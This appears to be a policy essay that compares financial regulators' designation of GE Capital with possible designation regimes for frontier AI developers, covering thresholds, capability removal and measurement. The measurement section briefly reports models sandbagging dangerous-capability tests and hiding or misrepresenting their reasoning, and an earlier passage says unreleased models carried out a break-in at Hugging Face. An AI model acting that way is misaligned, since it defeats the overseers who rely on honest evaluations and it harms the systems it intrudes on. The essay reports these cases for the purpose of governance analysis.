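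One argument for model-based rules is that they are practical. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes training compute as strongly correlated with capability among models of the same type, and fairly easy to define, measure and verify. Rules based on compute also spare small developers, because training the largest models is expensive. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples weaken the claim that compute tracks capability, but compute is still easier to measure than danger.

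Rules for large companies can also miss a dangerous model from a small one. The $1 billion threshold would not cover a developer that spends $200 million on a model that can help people make biological weapons. California's legislature acknowledged a similar gap in SB 53, stating that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. Ball and Ramakrishnan could reply that regulators have limited time and expertise and should concentrate on the largest developers. That is reasonable while only a few companies can build the most dangerous models, but less so as the cost of building them falls.

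Spending is probably still a better test than revenue. A start-up might raise $3 billion, spend half of it in a year on a model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, and have no sales. The three state laws would impose only their lighter duties on it. The proposed spending test would cover it from the year it planned to spend the money.

The state laws already combine the two approaches. A developer comes under these laws because of a model, but the developer's size determines how much it has to do, and the safety framework covers company-wide matters such as security and governance. Another proposal, in Lawfare, would bind every frontier developer to the rules of a self-regulatory organization, an industry body that can enforce its rules under government supervision. The executive branch was considering such a body in 2026.

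The Center for Data Innovation prefers a definition based on dangerous capabilities. A federal agency would develop the definition with industry and keep it up to date. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests using a threshold only as an initial screen. Regulators would then look at what the model can do, how the developer releases it and how many people it reaches. The Council's 2012 guidance likewise used its thresholds to pick out companies for closer study.

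Deciding whether an AI law covers models or companies does not settle how a developer can leave its special duties. Under the proposed spending test, a company could leave by cutting its research budget, even if it cut safety research. The Council designated GE Capital as a company, but rescinded the designation because the company's failure would do less damage than before. An AI law could include a similar test whether it covered models or companies.

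### The closest match to the Council's review

The EU's procedure for designating and reassessing models is the closest to the Council's review. The Commission judges a particular model against a list of criteria and can reverse its decision when the facts change. It requires new reasons for a reassessment, much as the Council asked in 2016 what had changed since it designated GE Capital.

The Council's analysis and the EU's criteria also both focus more on how much harm is possible than on how likely it is. The Council assumed GE Capital would fall into distress, and the EU's criteria concentrate on what a model can do and how far it reaches. A provider that makes theft of its model less likely may therefore get little credit, while one that removes a dangerous capability has a better argument for release from the special duties.

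The EU's procedure is weaker in one important way, because an AI provider has to request a reassessment and the Commission can decline. The Council had to review GE Capital's designation every year, even if the company did not ask.

A model might also leave the EU's class without becoming less dangerous. Because the act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, a provider could argue after a year or two that newer models have overtaken its own. The Commission might accept that as a new reason, even if the old model can still do everything that led to its designation.

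## Whether designation could lead AI developers to reduce risk

California, New York and Illinois don't release a developer from its special duties when it becomes safer, and the EU does so only in narrow cases. A government could write a law that released safer developers, but it would work only if developers could remove risk rather than pass it to someone else, and if doing so cost them less than the duties.

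### GE's changes and what a developer could do

GE made GE Capital less dangerous in several ways, and an AI developer has a rough equivalent of each.

| What GE did | What an AI developer could do | What would happen to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sold lending businesses | Sell a model | It would move to the buyer, and could grow if the seller kept a copy |
| Shrank GE Capital | Train models with less compute | It might not change |
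| Guaranteed GE Capital's debt | Buy insurance | Victims would get money, but the harm would still happen |
| Repaid short-term debt | Remove a dangerous capability or restrict access to it | It would fall, unless someone restored the capability or used a rival's model |

GE Capital's loans were mostly ordinary. The danger came from funding them with short-term debt, so a sale helped if the buyer had steadier funding. An AI model that can break into a bank's computers, by contrast, can still do so after it is sold. Model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, are also easy to copy. Unlike GE Capital with its loans, a developer could keep a copy of a model it sold, which would give thieves two targets. The sale would reduce risk only if the developer deleted its own copy and the buyer guarded the model better.

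Selling also made GE's exit cheap. Buyers paid for the loans, so GE lost only the difference between the price and what the loans were worth to it. A developer that deletes a capability loses all the income from it and has no buyer to make up the loss, so a change that removes risk will often cost more than one that transfers it to someone else.

Training a model with less compute reduces risk less reliably than shrinking a lender does. GE Capital's size mattered because a company with half the assets has half as much to sell off in a crisis, but a model trained with half the compute can be just as capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in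 all three state laws. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), pointed out that this statement would still be true if Anthropic's strongest models had used more.

Anthropic's older models also show how capability can grow after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) predicted text almost equally well after that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general ability. Anthropic attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success.

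A developer could therefore "shrink" just by improving its methods. If a new method made training three times as efficient, the developer could cut its training compute from 3 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 and still produce an equally dangerous model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has said a threshold of 10^26 alone may miss some capable models. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026, though it expects the change to bring more of its own models under regulation. A developer could still fall below that threshold by becoming more efficient.

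GE's guarantee of GE Capital's debt resembles insurance, but it could also prevent harm, because investors who expect GE to pay have less reason to pull their money out. A promise of compensation doesn't stop a hacker, though insurers can reduce risk indirectly by charging careless AI developers more, if they can tell which ones are careless. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer has, and payment can't undo deaths. Mehta (2026) adds in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that a central bank can supply money when private protection fails in finance, but no similar rescue exists once a misaligned AI system has spread.

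GE Capital's repayment of short-term debt is the closest comparison, because it removed the most likely cause of a panic. A developer can similarly remove a dangerous capability or limit who can use it. Limiting access costs less than removing the capability, since the developer can still sell to vetted customers. But access limits don't stop a thief who copies the model, or a model that acts against its developer's instructions, and the developer can lift them at any time. GE Capital could likewise borrow again, and its American commercial paper did rise in early 2016.

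### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up part of a dangerous capability in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. In Moonshot's tests on exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

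Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57 points. The cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, so the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training added, which suggests the company could not easily remove what K3 had already learned. Some of the remaining skill probably also comes from ordinary programming ability, since a model that understands software well can find flaws in it.

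Moonshot made the cuts to limit misuse, not because of a designation. It planned to publish the model's weights so that anyone could download them. A developer can't recall an open model or restrict access to it later, so it has a good reason to remove dangerous capabilities before release. But people who download the weights can train the model further, and some may be able to restore what Moonshot removed.

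Attackers could also use DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which by Moonshot's count scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released. If DeepSeek's was the best open model available, the cuts kept attackers from getting a tool about five points better than one they could already get, rather than 9.5. The cuts were still worthwhile, because Moonshot gave up some capability without any legal reward. A designation would have to persuade developers to make larger cuts, or cuts that cost them more.

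### Keeping the best models inside the company

A developer could also keep a dangerous model for its own use. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models. Both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's internal models included one each from August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above its best released model.

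Keeping a model internal reduces the risk that outsiders will misuse it. But an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Employees still use it, thieves can try to steal it, and it may help to build more powerful models. An internal model can also do harm outside the company. Unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

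How many duties a developer avoids by withholding a model depends on the law. Mehta notes that the EU imposes some duties while a company is developing a model for the market, but largely leaves out systems the company never intends to sell. California covers internal models better because its rules on safety frameworks and risk summaries extend to internal use. A law that exempted developers who withheld their best models would reward them for moving the risk to where outsiders can see less of it.

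A developer may also lose less than it seems by withholding a model. It can still use the model to speed up its own research, and Mills reported that some people favor letting outsiders benefit through products for particular fields, such as science and mathematics. The developer would then keep part of the income and most of the capability.

### When release is worth the cost

The exit condition used for GE also applies to AI developers. A company changes its business if the expected saving from release from designation, pS, plus its other gains, G, exceeds its loss, L. All the figures in this example are invented yearly amounts that continue for the same length of time.

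Suppose a developer's special duties cost it $100 million a year, and making a change that regulators want would give it an 80% chance of being released from them. Its expected saving is $80 million a year. That would justify dropping a capability that earns $50 million a year, for an average gain of $30 million a year, but not leaving frontier development, which earns the developer $2 billion a year. The duties would have to cost more than $2.5 billion a year to justify leaving, and a developer facing such costs would probably sue, as MetLife did, or move to another country.

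The chance of release matters as much as the cost of the duties. If that chance is 40%, the expected saving falls to $40 million, and the developer keeps the $50 million capability. A vague standard like the one the Council used for GE Capital could therefore prevent a change that a clear standard would have produced. But if dropping the capability also saved $15 million a year in security and legal costs, the total expected gain would be $55 million, and the developer would drop it even with a 40% chance of release.

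Developers would tend to give up the capabilities that earn them the least, which may not be the most dangerous ones. Few customers will pay for help making a biological weapon, so a developer loses little by removing that ability, unless removing it also makes the model worse at ordinary biology. Hacking skill is harder to give up, because security teams can use it to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them.

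GE could give up most of its finance business because it had large industrial businesses to return to. Anthropic and OpenAI mainly sell access to their models and have no comparable business to return to. If either stopped improving its models, it would lose customers to rivals with better ones. Google and Meta are more like GE, since both earn most of their money from advertising, but they may consider advanced AI necessary to protect that business.

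The GE Capital employees who moved to Wells Fargo took their knowledge of lending with them, which was not dangerous. But if an AI developer closed its frontier research, many of its researchers would join competitors and bring what they knew about training powerful models. A designation is therefore more likely to change what a specialist developer builds, and who can use it, than to lead the company to leave the field.

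### A designation that rewards developers for becoming safer

Under the three state laws, a developer cannot be released from its duties by becoming safer, so the cost of those duties, however high, gives it no reason to remove a dangerous capability. The best argument for a new kind of designation is that it would give developers such a reason, and that they would have to produce evidence of safety to be released.

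Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law applying only to models with dangerous properties discourages developers from looking for those properties. A law could instead cover developers based on their spending, then reduce the duties of those that show they have lowered the risk. A developer would keep its full duties until it had looked for dangers, fixed them and let outsiders check the result, so it would gain nothing by avoiding testing.

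Mehta proposes something close to this, a tier of "Systemically Important AI Institutions" based partly on the rules for the largest banks. It would start as a voluntary pilot and cover the systems that developers use internally. Developers with riskier systems would face stricter controls, such as more audits, tighter limits on the tools their models can use, or slower deployment, rather than higher capital requirements.

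One of Mehta's measures multiplies a model's training compute by two scores between 0 and 1, one for autonomy (how independently the model can act) and one for reach (how many people and systems it could affect). A model with a compute value of 100, an autonomy score of 0.8 and a reach score of 0.5 would get a result of 40. If the developer halved the reach score by restricting access, the result would fall to 20. A developer can't get to zero by keeping a powerful model internal, because the reach score has a minimum for the most capable models.

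This measure would reward developers for restricting access but not for taking out hacking material, as Moonshot did. Taking it out doesn't change a model's compute, autonomy or reach, so the result would still be 40. Mehta includes a separate trigger that tightens controls when a model crosses a limit on a test of dangerous capabilities, and a developer could avoid that by removing a capability. But if designation is meant to encourage such removals, tests of specific dangers should count for more than compute.

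Mehta would also tighten the controls when AI is advancing quickly across the industry and relax them when progress slows. This could discourage a race, but it weakens the reward for reducing risk, because a developer might make its own models safer and still face heavier controls if its competitors sped up.

Relief should come in steps, because a developer facing an all-or-nothing choice, as GE did, may decide to do nothing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that duties cost a developer $100 million a year and that it can make three improvements, costing $10 million, $20 million and $90 million a year. If it must make all three to win release, it would spend $120 million to save $100 million, so it makes none. If each improvement instead cuts the cost of its duties by $30 million, it makes the two cheaper ones. The last $10 million in duties would be basic reporting and inspections that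 never end, so that supervision would not stop entirely, as the Federal Reserve's supervision of GE Capital did on the day of the vote.

The drawback of smaller rewards is that a developer would no longer drop the $50 million capability from the earlier example to save $30 million. A regulator could address this by giving more relief for removing more dangerous capabilities, but it would need to know which capabilities those are.

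Regulators could also reward changes that companies make before any duties begin. In June 2025 Representative Bill Foster introduced a bill to change how the Council designates companies, according to congress.wiki's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025*. Before proposing a designation, the Council would have to find that other measures, or a plan from the company, would be impracticable or insufficient. A similar rule for AI would let a developer offer to remove a capability before releasing a model. This would be most useful for open models, because a promise to fix one after release offers little protection.

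The EU might be able to reward safeguards under its existing AI Act. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model belongs in the act's systemic-risk class only if it is among the most advanced and also poses a systemic risk in practice. If the European Commission and the courts agreed, a provider with excellent safeguards would have a real argument for removing its model from the class. Otherwise, even near-perfect safeguards could not remove it.

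### How developers could game the measures

A developer that gets relief for a better score has a reason to improve the score in the easiest way. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear rules about counting compute to keep models just below a threshold, which would force regulators to audit how the companies train their models. Limits on other measures have the same weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become better at understanding and monitoring its models. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan replied that a limit on loss alone could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning and so make their models harder to align.

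A company can report accurate figures that overstate how much it has reduced risk. Among its risk measures, GE listed a 98% drop in the number of institutions that had committed to lend to GE Capital, but most of the banks were still exposed through GE. If the Council had rewarded that drop by itself, it would have rewarded GE heavily for a small change in the banks' exposure.

Bank regulators have had a similar problem for years. Banks must hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts risky loans more heavily than safe ones, and large banks may use their own models to calculate it. Some chose assumptions that lowered the total, so regulators set a floor, which Mehta puts at 72.5% of the standard formula's result. If the formula gives $100 billion and a bank's own model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers should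 likewise publish both their own risk scores and scores from a standard method, so that outsiders can see any large gap between them.

A floor limits how much a developer can gain from favorable assumptions, but it doesn't help if the standard method measures the wrong thing. Combining several measures protects better against this. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic proposes looking at what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI systems is done by AI. A developer could still manipulate one of these measures, but would find it harder to improve all of them without becoming safer. A combined standard is also less predictable, however, so the developer would think its release from designation less likely.

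### Rivals and prestige

If one developer removes a capability, its customers may buy it from another. Suppose 100 criminals use a model for hacking. The developer removes that capability, and 80 of them switch to a rival's model that is just as good. The developer can report that criminal hacking with its model has ended, but the change has stopped only 20 people. Similarly, much of GE Capital's reported reduction in short-term funding came from moving deposits to other banks.

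Customers could also move to a less careful developer. If one developer stops selling hacking tools to vetted security firms, those firms may buy from a rival that doesn't check its customers. A regulator may have no power over a rival in another country. Mehta suggests common minimum standards, like those bank regulators have, and thinks agreement among the United States, the EU and one other major jurisdiction would help even if others refused to join.

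Neither problem justifies waiting for every competitor to act. If each developer could keep a dangerous capability because another had it, none would remove it. A regulator could offer the same relief to all the developers it covers, so none would have to give up the capability alone. It could also focus on capabilities that no open model has yet, where one developer's restraint still makes a large difference.

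A designation might also appeal to AI developers, because customers and investors might take the "systemically important" label as proof that a developer makes the best models. A designation can help a company compete, as a Texas bank claimed of GE Capital. Suppose the label in the earlier example adds $40 million a year in profit. Losing the designation would then save the developer only $60 million a year, and an 80% chance of that is worth $48 million, so the developer would keep the $50 million capability.

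Nobody knows how valuable such a label would be, and the effect might be small for a company that is already famous. Regulators could reduce its value as advertising by publishing the specific dangers that led to the designation, for example that the company's models can help criminals break into hospitals and that the company has not shown it can prevent this.

### Whether anyone can measure the reduction

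Measurement is the most serious problem. The Council could compare GE Capital's figures with reports the company had filed with the Federal Reserve, and commercial paper was easy to count, but AI has no comparable accounts. Mehta points out that some models deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities when they recognize the tests, a practice known as sandbagging. Researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or invent a misleading explanation of it.

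Showing that a capability is gone is harder than showing that it exists. One successful attack proves that a model can hack, but a hundred failed attacks may only mean that the testers used the wrong method. Suppose ten developers claim to have removed a capability, and four have not. If the test detects a remaining capability 75% of the time, it will on average clear the six that succeeded and one that did not, so one in seven of the developers released from designation would still have a dangerous model.

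Outside evaluators also depend on developers for information. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with the power to demand documents would see more than the public does, but it would still have to interpret them.

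The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined the framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers and found it much more detailed on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk, where to set thresholds and who would do the assessments. A government that wrote a designation law now would have to build most of the measurement system itself.

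Designation could begin with things that are easier to measure. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much of it goes to making models more capable. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that companies could exploit loopholes in the basic method, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, which is too small to hide such a drop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers the use of computing power, along with how well people oversee AI agents and the share of the company's research that AI performs.

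These numbers measure how fast a developer is moving and how closely it watches its systems, but not whether a particular model is dangerous. Evaluators need access to the model to judge that. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* recommends that institutions serving the public interest do the evaluations, and that any agreement combine several years of funding from developers with access to their internal systems. Mehta's second measure gives more credit for tests by independent people with fuller access. An hour of testing with full access to a model's internals counts five times as much as an hour by someone who can only send the model questions.

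Imperfect tests can still justify easing a developer's duties, provided that regulators can restore them. If a developer removes a capability from a model and skilled outsiders with full access fail to restore it by retraining, the risk has probably fallen. The regulator could then reduce the developer's duties for a year and test again with newer methods. This would limit the damage from a mistake, except with an open model, which people would keep using after the regulator reversed its decision.

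### Supervising developers without trying to shrink them

Some people would see the search for an exit as a mistake. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that one of the main jobs of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and the government understand what frontier AI can do. A developer that leaves the special regime tells the government less, even if it is safer. They also think safety depends on a company's continuing work, because people keep finding new ways to attack a model after its release. A developer could meet every condition for leaving the regime and still have a serious security failure three months later.

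On this view, designation should work as it does for the largest banks, which regulators supervise for as long as they remain large. A leading AI developer would stay under supervision while it worked at the frontier, and regulators would judge the designation by what it helped them learn and prevent rather than by how many companies escaped it. The Trump administration has considered a regulator of this kind. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who chairs the Council, reportedly helped develop a plan for an independent body modeled on FINRA. FINRA oversees American brokerage firms, which don't expect to leave its supervision by becoming safer.

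Permanent supervision suits specialist AI developers better than GE's route does, because they have no other business to return to. A developer could still earn lighter duties in steps while continuing to report incidents and admit inspectors. But supervisors can miss things. The Federal Reserve had access to GE Capital in 2015, when managers lowered their projections of insurance claims, and GE did not announce a large charge until January 2018. AI changes much faster than insurance, and its developers know far more about their models than any regulator does. If a model can reliably help someone make a biological weapon, removing that ability is much safer than relying on close supervision of its developer.
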